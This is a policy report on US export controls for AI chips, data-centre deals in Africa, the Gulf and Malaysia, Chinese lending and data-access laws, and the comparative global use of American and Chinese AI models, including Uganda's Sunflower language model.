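Export controls traditionally apply to the physical chip. Nvidia needs a licence to ship an advanced chip to Alibaba in China, and since November 2023 it has also needed one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere else. The end of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this second requirement until BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026 (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained to Kessler that the guidance let Chinese firms keep chips they might have obtained through loopholes or smuggling. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

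These controls had a gap that even perfect enforcement would not have closed. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia processors, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to Alibaba over the internet. Alibaba could then train a model on them without importing any chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it takes effect on publication while the public can still comment. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable. A data centre that takes on such a customer later must apply for a licence itself, and one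 that already had such a customer has 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Alibaba can therefore rent American chips in Malaysia to recommend shoes to shoppers, but it can rent large numbers of them to train Qwen only if the data centre has a licence.

These limits apply to data centres "wherever located", and the location of the customer's headquarters determines whether the supplier needs a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the limits more narrowly, as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea.

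The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if they report on their chips. The table applies the new rules to imaginary data centres.

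| Location | Owner | Customer | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A Malaysian company | Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because of the location |
| Malaysia | Microsoft | Malaysian hospitals | No, if Microsoft meets the reporting conditions |
| Malaysia | Microsoft | Alibaba, training a large model | Yes, because of the customer |
| Kenya | A Kenyan company | Kenyan banks | No |
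| Kenya | A Kenyan company | Alibaba, training a large model | Yes, because of the customer |

The first two rows show that the rule also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian cloud company has to apply for permission and wait for an answer, while Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without that delay. BIS has a plausible reason to treat them differently, since it can more easily inspect and punish a company whose parent is in the United States. Malaysian hospitals may not notice the difference, because they can rent from either company, but it will matter to a government that wants its own companies to own the country's computing power.

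Fear of diversion has some basis. Johnson cites reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. But the five countries are in the two regions that Just Security identifies as contested markets, where the export programme is supposed to win customers from China. Slow or unpredictable licensing could make a Chinese offer more attractive there, though Huawei has so few chips to spare that most buyers would have to wait anyway.

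BIS can still extend its restrictions. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States and tighter controls on the American technology they buy. Some governments have negotiated better terms. Qatar, for example, can import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips under a November agreement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

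### Chips that China buys

While the US government was working to limit the hardware Chinese companies could rent, it was also allowing them to buy some of the same kind. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the Blackwell line. In return, the US government would receive 25 percent of the revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

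In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau now considers each application on its merits if the seller shows that the sale will not reduce the supply available to customers in the United States, that the Chinese buyer screens its own users, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The supply condition does not protect buyers in other countries, such as Brazil or Kenya, from shortages.

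The law normally keeps information about BIS's export licences confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish it. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

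The largest approvals went to consumer internet companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from its American competitor AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. One part of the US government therefore approved sales to companies that another part, the Pentagon, lists as a security concern. The listing doesn't show that the chips would serve the Chinese armed forces, because these companies have large commercial uses for AI.

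An approved chip may not have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Other evidence suggests that few chips arrived. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Kessler said in July that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few". EconoTimes also cites a report that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it holds some licences. The approvals are good evidence of what Washington was willing to sell, but not of how much computing power China gained.

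Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump at the July hearing of using export controls as a bargaining chip in talks with Beijing. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its main trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China. Kessler defended the department's record and said it was important to enforce the restrictions already in place. If Meeks is right, a Malaysian or Brazilian company's access to American chips may depend partly on negotiations between Washington and Beijing, even if the company follows the rules.

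## What do recipients get from a digital infrastructure deal?

Kenya has dealt with both Chinese and American suppliers. In 2019 it borrowed from a Chinese state bank to build a national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. That centre is open, and Kenya owes money for it. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a much larger data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, which has not been built and for which Kenya owes nothing.

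The table compares these projects with three others and separates what the parties announced from what existed by early December 2026.

| Deal | Who pays | Who owns and runs it | What the recipient promised | Announced | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamniadio, Senegal | Senegal, with a Chinese state loan | The Senegalese state, with technical support from Huawei | To repay the loan | A national data centre | The data centre, opened in 2021 |
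| Konza, Kenya | Kenya, with a Chinese state loan | The Kenyan state, which wants a private operator | To repay the loan and spend it on a Huawei contract | A data centre, a government cloud, and network, traffic and public safety systems | The first phase of the data centre, in 2020 |
| UAE–US campus | G42 and its partners | G42 builds, and American companies help to run it | To cut AI ties with China, invest in American data centres and control access | 5 gigawatts | Two buildings with 0.2 gigawatts |
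| US–Qatar agreement | Qatar's AI company and American data centre operators | The same companies | To meet American security rules | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | An agreement, announced in November 2026 |
| Olkaria, Kenya | G42 and its partners, if Kenya guarantees payments | G42 would build it to run Microsoft's cloud | To move government data to the cloud | 0.1 gigawatts, growing to 1 gigawatt | Nothing |

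### Two data centres built on Chinese loans

Senegal's data centre is in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. The Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) lent the money, and Huawei supplied equipment and technical support. The South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management* puts the cost at $150 million, while The Southern African Times' *Senegal to move all government data to Huawei-run Data Centre* (2021) puts it at 70 million euros, or about $83 million at the time.

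The two figures may refer to different loans. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* links the centre to a 2018 loan worth about $160 million in 2023 prices. That loan was for Smart Senegal, a wider programme that also included an undersea cable, public wifi, school networks and a public security system. But another AidData record describes a 2015 loan of RMB 530 million that covered a data centre in Diamniadio. That loan was worth about $82 million when the centre opened, so it probably paid for the building.

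The Senegalese data centre can store 1,000 terabytes, about as much as fifty large hard disks. That is useful for government records and websites, but it is not a facility for training AI models. The centre was built with Chinese money and equipment, and at its opening in June 2021 President Macky Sall ordered the government to move all state data there, including data held abroad. The Southern African Times calls the centre "Huawei-run" in its headline, but credits Huawei only with equipment and support in the article.

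The terms for Konza are clearer. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan*, Kenya borrowed about $185 million, in 2023 prices, at 2 percent interest over 19.5 years, with nothing to repay for the first seven. The loan had to pay for a contract that Huawei had signed nearly two years earlier, in June 2017, so Kenya had chosen its supplier before it had the finance.

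Huawei completed the first phase of the data centre in July 2020. By June 2022, when the whole project was due to end, the bank had paid out just under half the loan. TechTrendsKE's *Konza’s Data Centre Was Built for the State* reports that the government now wants a private investor to run the centre. Techweez (2024), a Kenyan technology site, reports that a financing agreement with the Italian bank UniCredit covered $391 million of basic infrastructure for the surrounding city, more than twice the Chinese contribution.

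### The Gulf agreements

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 26-square-kilometre campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 will build the campus and run it with several American companies. The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The UAE therefore hosts the campus but can't freely choose who rents its computing power.

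The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that, in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres belonging to Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt project costing $30 billion. Two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity were complete by early December 2026, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4 percent of the whole campus's.

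The rest may look quite different from the original plan. Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, and in April it published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four people told Reuters that officials will probably spread the data centres across the country and may put some of them underground. G42 said work was going as planned. Hosting important American infrastructure may also make a country a target for some of America's enemies.

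Under Qatar's agreement, announced on 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise the export of up to 100,000 advanced chips for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The agreement covers only export permission, so someone still has to buy the chips. The maximum total is about one chip for every ten residents, and QAI's share alone is about fifty times what Huawei offered Egypt. In return, Qatar has to control physical and remote access to the chips and check who uses them, and American officials will monitor whether it does.

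### Why the Olkaria project stalled

G42 and Microsoft announced an initial investment of $1 billion in Kenya, including a data centre powered by geothermal energy. The centre was to open within 24 months of the final agreements and run Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy, encouraging ministries and state companies to move their data to the cloud. The package also included training, internet connections and an AI model in Swahili and English.

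The talks broke down over who would bear the risk. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the companies wanted the government to commit to buying a fixed amount of computing capacity every year. If Kenya had guaranteed, say, $100 million a year and used only $30 million of it, taxpayers would have paid $70 million for idle machines. Such a guarantee resembles a loan, except that the debt arises only if there are too few customers. Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, says in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) that the guarantees would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment.

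Kenyan leaders also blamed the electricity supply. President William Ruto said that powering the centre would mean switching off half the country, and Okoth said it would consume more than half of Kenya's power. But by Okoth's own figures, Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts and uses 2,400 at peak times, so the full one-gigawatt project would take a third of that capacity. That is still more than the 600 megawatts to spare, which was a good reason not to promise the full project. The first phase needed only 100 megawatts, which Kenya could have supplied on these figures, so a lack of power doesn't explain why that phase stalled.

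Accounts of the project's status vary. In May 2026 John Tanui, the principal secretary at Kenya's information ministry, said that talks were continuing. Officials were also discussing a smaller 60-megawatt centre with a local developer, according to Tolomia. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. A month later, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project".

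### Malaysia between two suppliers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Many of these centres use Nvidia chips, and some depend on Chinese customers. Malaysia therefore needs both Washington's permission for the chips and Chinese companies to rent them.

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend processors "at national scale". Malaysia would install 3,000 of them by 2026 and use a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here". The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei a day after the speech, without explanation. The ministry then said the government had no part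 in the project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

Very little hardware seems to have been involved. Developing Telecoms reports that Teo described a first system in the same speech, with eight Ascend chips and run by the Malaysian company Skyvast. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Both statements could be true if Skyvast got its chips from someone else. The timing suggests that Malaysia retreated under American pressure, though nobody has shown that Washington asked it to.

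The legal position was also confusing. During a dispute with Beijing, the US Commerce Department had just removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its warning about Ascend chips, so Malaysian officials had to guess how much of the warning still applied.

In 2026 they turned to Huawei again, considering its chips for the national AI project. The 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project would give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in commercial data centre and cloud investment, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), about sixty times the project's value.

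Much of that investment now looks less secure. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that by 13 November, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres were on hold. This was several days before Washington announced its new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia. The trade minister told operators to comply with the American rules. The government was also considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

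Malaysia has its own reasons to want better records of who uses the chips in its data centres. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. If officials can't tell who uses the chips, they can't reassure the US government or defend an honest operator. Huawei could reduce Malaysia's dependence on American permission, but it has too few chips to replace Nvidia there.

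### Whose law reaches the data

A data centre is subject to the law of the country where it is located, but the company that runs it may also have to obey the government of its home country.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. It does not specify whether this covers a customer's data in another country. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law did not oblige the company to install secret access or bind its foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse the state. His argument seems stronger, because Chinese courts do not act independently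 of the Communist Party. It shows that Beijing could compel a company to help, but not that it has done so in Dakar or Nairobi.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is more explicit about foreign data. A provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if the data are stored abroad. Police generally need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages and files, and a provider can challenge an order in court. The act adds another ground for doing so when an order conflicts with the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, but none of the five countries discussed here has.

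Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, is a closer American equivalent of the Chinese law than the CLOUD Act, which mainly serves criminal investigations. Section 702 gave intelligence agencies the power to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person, though a court approves the general procedures. American companies can contest demands more openly than Chinese companies can, but a Kenyan whose messages an agency collects gets little protection from either system.

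Foreign governments' access to data depends as much on the contracts as on the laws. Huawei built the centre at Diamniadio, but if Senegalese officials run it and control remote maintenance, Huawei holds no data to hand over. Microsoft would run the cloud service at Olkaria, so it would hold the data and be subject to the CLOUD Act. The Olkaria plan included a "trusted data zone", in which data from other countries could remain subject to those countries' laws while stored in Kenya. Kenya could promise this under its own law, but the promise would not bind an American court. On paper, then, the US government would have a clearer legal route to data at Olkaria than the Chinese government has to data at Diamniadio. A customer can limit either government's access by encrypting its files and keeping the keys.

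### The African Union headquarters

Encryption and local control also help protect data from secret access, which doesn't require legal authority. The best-known allegation of such access concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China paid for the building, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied much of its computer equipment.

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers at the African Union's headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. Unnamed people inside the organisation told the newspaper that technicians had discovered the transfers in January 2017, after they had gone on for five years. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union Commission, also denied it, and Huawei said it had not taken any data.

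Le Monde published no network records that outsiders could check. The denials are not independent evidence either, because China and Huawei had reputations to protect and the African Union depended on Chinese support. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019. Its leaders may have disbelieved the report, or they may have valued the equipment more than secrecy.

There is firmer evidence for a later case. In December 2020, Reuters described an internal memo saying that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the headquarters' security cameras. China denied involvement. Even if the memo was right, the case is weak evidence against Huawei, because hackers can break into equipment from any supplier. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and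 added hidden surveillance tools. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the nightly transfers to Shanghai because it comes from the agency's own files.

### Do Chinese loans trap borrowers?

Critics accuse China of "debt-trap diplomacy", or lending poor countries more than they can repay so that it can take their assets or influence their governments. They usually cite Hambantota, a port that Sri Lanka built with Chinese loans and in 2017 leased to a Chinese company for 99 years.

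Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire examined that case in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth* (2021) and found that China had not seized the port over an unpaid debt. Sri Lanka leased it for $1.1 billion to raise foreign currency, mostly because of its debts to other lenders, and still had to repay the Chinese loans for the port.

The terms at Konza don't look like a trap either. At 2 percent, interest on the full $185 million would be $3.7 million a year. It would be $14.8 million at the 8 percent rate on the 12-year dollar bonds Kenya sold in May 2019, a month after it signed the Konza loan. AidData calculates that about 56 percent of the loan is effectively a gift, once future repayments are valued in today's money. To cancel out this benefit, Huawei would have had to charge Kenya about 2.25 times a competitive price. It may have charged something extra, since no competitor could use the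 loan to make a better offer.

Senegal's terms are less certain. AidData lists the 2018 loan at 2 percent interest over 20 years, but it assumed those figures based on the bank's usual practice.

A cheap loan can still be hard to repay. AidData marks the Konza loan as showing financial distress because it was part of a debt restructuring. According to AidData, China Eximbank also agreed in March 2021, during the pandemic, to suspend payments on two other Kenyan loans for about three months. Konza can't have caused much of Kenya's repayment trouble, since the country borrowed more than $3 billion from the same bank for a railway.

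*How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 Chinese loan contracts and found unusually broad secrecy clauses. About 30 percent of the contracts also required a special bank account that the lender could use as security. AidData records that Kenya agreed in 2017 to a similar account, held in escrow by a third party, to support two China Eximbank loans for fibre networks that Huawei built. Such accounts can put a Chinese lender ahead of other creditors, and secrecy prevents taxpayers from finding out. Borrowers therefore have good reason to demand published contracts and competing bids, even though the evidence doesn't support the claim that China lends in order to seize assets.

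### Do American deals favour rich countries?

The largest American agreements have gone to countries that could pay for the chips themselves. The UAE and Qatar have oil and gas wealth, cheap energy and state funds that can invest in the United States. Kenya had geothermal power and customers, but it couldn't guarantee enough revenue.

This leaves poor countries with little computing power at a high price. Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 chip there cost $13.55 an hour, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to the head of a price-tracking company quoted by allAfrica. A start-up renting eight chips for a year would pay about $950,000 in Africa and $513,000 at the average price. The company's head blames scarce supply and expensive energy. A global shortage can make this worse, because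 chips that go to Qatar are unavailable to a data centre in Nairobi.

American officials can reply that Gulf data centres will serve poorer countries too. The Commerce Department says the UAE campus will offer fast service to people within 3,200 kilometres, almost half the world's population. Nairobi is slightly outside that range, though most users would not notice the extra delay. Renting computing power from Abu Dhabi could well be cheaper for a Kenyan company than paying for a local centre with unreliable demand. But the data would leave Kenya, and most of the jobs and tax revenue would be abroad too.

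The US also finances some projects in poorer countries. Africa Briefing reports that the US Export-Import Bank is backing a data centre under construction in Côte d'Ivoire. This is the same kind of help China gave Senegal, but one project doesn't amount to a lending programme comparable to China's.

The contrast with China is weaker for advanced chips. China financed storage centres and networks in poorer countries, which are valuable but can't do the work of Stargate UAE. It has not supplied those countries with AI chips in large numbers either. Governments that mainly need somewhere safe to keep their records can also borrow from other lenders. Mauritania, Senegal's northern neighbour, opened a national data centre in May 2025 with a €15 million loan from the European Investment Bank, according to *Construction of a Datacenter in Nouakchott, Mauritania* (2025) by the EEAS, the European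 Union's diplomatic service.

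## Whose models does the world use, and why?

Most AI users outside China use American chatbots, but Chinese models lead among the models that developers download and adapt. A chatbot's user count measures how many people use a finished product, while a download usually means that an engineer or an automated program has fetched a component to build with.

### Chatbots

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Both figures come from the companies themselves. Many people use both, so the combined total is smaller than 2.2 billion. Neither app is officially available in China, so nearly all these users live elsewhere. Chinese chatbots also have hundreds of millions of users,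 mostly in China.

*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, estimates use by country from activity on devices that run Microsoft's software, adjusted for people who use other devices or have no internet access. It estimates that about one person in six used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in any of these countries, so DeepSeek's popularity there partly reflects a lack of alternatives.

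That explanation doesn't work for most of Africa, where ChatGPT is available. Microsoft estimates that Africans use DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions, and attributes this to DeepSeek's free chatbot and partnerships with Huawei. Microsoft sells competing AI and has invested in OpenAI. It also can't directly observe much activity on phones, which most Africans use to go online, so its estimate for Africa is less certain than its figures for countries with many Windows computers.

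### Downloads

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and hosts more than 3 million of them. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) calculated that Chinese models had received 41 percent of downloads over the previous year, more than those of any other country. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that China's overtook America's in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

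Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A bank may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while an automated test may download it again every time an engineer changes a line of code. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models.

Some of the most downloaded models are also very different from ChatGPT. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 helps software find sentences with similar meanings and can't hold a conversation. Users and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. The entire Qwen family had 2.045 billion downloads. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022.

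Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. China's 41 percent share is therefore weak evidence of who supplies the most capable models. Alibaba benefits from publishing Qwen in many sizes. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that DeepSeek is stronger among large models, and that newer developers such as Moonshot account for very few downloads.

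About 86 percent of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5 percent of models account for 99 percent of all downloads. About half of all downloads over the past four years were of models published by individuals and groups with no obvious home country, many of whom publish converted copies of other people's models.

### Derivative models

A derivative model is better evidence of use than a download, because someone has to train or convert the original to make it. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in August 2026. The Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

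Alibaba's own figure is much higher. It told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Alibaba and Hugging Face probably count different things. In the spring, Hugging Face found about 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 models when it included every model tagged Qwen. At the same ratio, its August count would have been about 268,000, which would explain most of the difference. Models on other websites, including one that Alibaba runs, could account for the rest.

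Qwen's lead over Google also depends on the type of derivative. A dataset called *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, of which 94,320 are adapters. An adapter is a small file that adjusts a model's behaviour without changing its original weights, so it takes little computing power to make. Among derivatives classed as fine-tuned, meaning the model was trained further, Google was ahead with 32,433 to Qwen's 28,908. Many serious projects use adapters, so Qwen's lead is still meaningful, but it is smaller than the totals suggest. These figures exclude models that companies adapt and keep private.

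### Traffic on marketplaces

OpenRouter is an American marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. In July 2026 its six most popular models were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. In August seven of its top ten were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

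These rankings measure actual use, which downloads do not, but OpenRouter's customers are unusual. They are developers who want to compare models and switch easily, so they are more likely than others to notice a low price. A large company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and the rankings don't count that traffic or anything people type into ChatGPT. On Vercel, another American platform for developers, open models from all countries handled just under a third of requests in June.

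Rankings by volume also favour cheap models. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, and the Chinese company Zhipu charges $4.40 for its open-weight GLM-5.2. At those prices, Claude Fable 5 could earn as much from output as GLM-5.2 with about one eleventh of the output tokens.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by measuring how long the best open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this is roughly the gap between the two countries' public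 models.

The gap varies widely by task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the problems, compared with 70 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 74 percent for the best model. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent, and most other open models scored below 10 percent. A company that builds websites would lose little performance by choosing GLM, but a laboratory might lose a lot.

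Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in August that he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese companies led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or during 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face's whole business is hosting open models. In early December, the strongest public models were still American.

### What a billion tokens costs

Suppose a company needs 1 billion output tokens a month, enough for about 2 million answers of 500 tokens each. The table uses the list prices that 凤凰网 and 龙 report. For self-hosting, it uses the May 2026 rental prices for an Nvidia H100 chip, $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa.

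| Option | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic | $50,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic | $5,000 |
| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | $4,400 |
| GLM-5.2 on 16 rented chips, at the world average price | $85,500 |
| GLM-5.2 on 16 rented chips, at the African price | $158,300 |
| Qwen3.8-27B on one rented chip, at the world average price | $5,300 |
| Qwen3.8-27B on one rented chip, at the African price | $9,900 |

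The calculation leaves out input tokens, which cost extra on the hosted services, and the engineers who would run the company's own system. The example uses two servers because GLM-5.2 has more than 700 billion parameters. At one byte each, they need over 700 gigabytes of memory, more than a standard server with eight H100s has.

Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers is by far the company's most expensive option at this volume. The model is free, but the company pays for its chips even when no one is using them. At the world average price, it would need to process about 1.7 billion tokens a month before its own servers became cheaper than Claude Fable 5. To beat Zhipu's price, it would need to process more than 19 billion a month, or about 7,400 every second. A small model such as Qwen3.8-27B is much more practical to run because it fits on one chip. This helps explain why developers download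 small models so much more often.

The table also shows that Haiku, an American model, costs nearly the same as GLM-5.2. Comparing a Chinese model only with the most expensive American one therefore exaggerates the price difference between the countries. A fair comparison would also account for quality, and GLM-5.2 is probably more capable than Haiku.

Prices per token can also mislead because some models use more tokens than others to finish the same job. On DeepSWE, a task cost $3.99 on average with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Claude Fable 5, with nearly the same success rate. Fable 5 cost about 3 times as much per task, while its list price is 11 times that of GLM-5.2.

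Low prices may not last either. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Its customers had some protection, since other companies can host the same models and charge less.

In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, more than any other problem, and 23 percent named the difficulty of deploying and hosting them. Half the developers used both open and closed models, perhaps because they send easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one.

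### Sunflower in Uganda

Uganda has about 40 languages, and the large AI companies support few of them well. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, set out to cover all the country's languages in one model, Sunflower. Many of the languages are related, so learning one can improve a model's performance in similar ones, even those with little available text.

In *Sunflower* (2025), Akera, Ouma and colleagues describe building their models from two sizes of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Much of the writing they needed was not online, so they scanned out-of-print books, transcribed radio programmes and matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse. They trained Qwen further on this text and then trained it to follow instructions. They also used pairs of good and bad answers to teach it, for example, that the king of Buganda is called the Kabaka.

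Akera and colleagues found that the larger of their Sunflower models translated more accurately than any competitor they tested in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. When they asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, ChatGPT took the question to be about distances, while Sunflower explained the procedure. The developers chose the example and ran the tests themselves, but the result is plausible because they had collected data that a company in California or Hangzhou had little commercial reason to look for.

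For newer work, Sunbird turned to Google's Gemma, which is better suited to phones and speech. In May 2026 it published *sunbirdtutor-gemma-4-e2b*, a tutor for Ugandan primary schools that keeps Gemma's built-in ability to understand spoken language. A preview of a more general model, *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B*, covers text and speech in 69 African languages, but its speech recognition still makes about 47 errors per 100 words on average.

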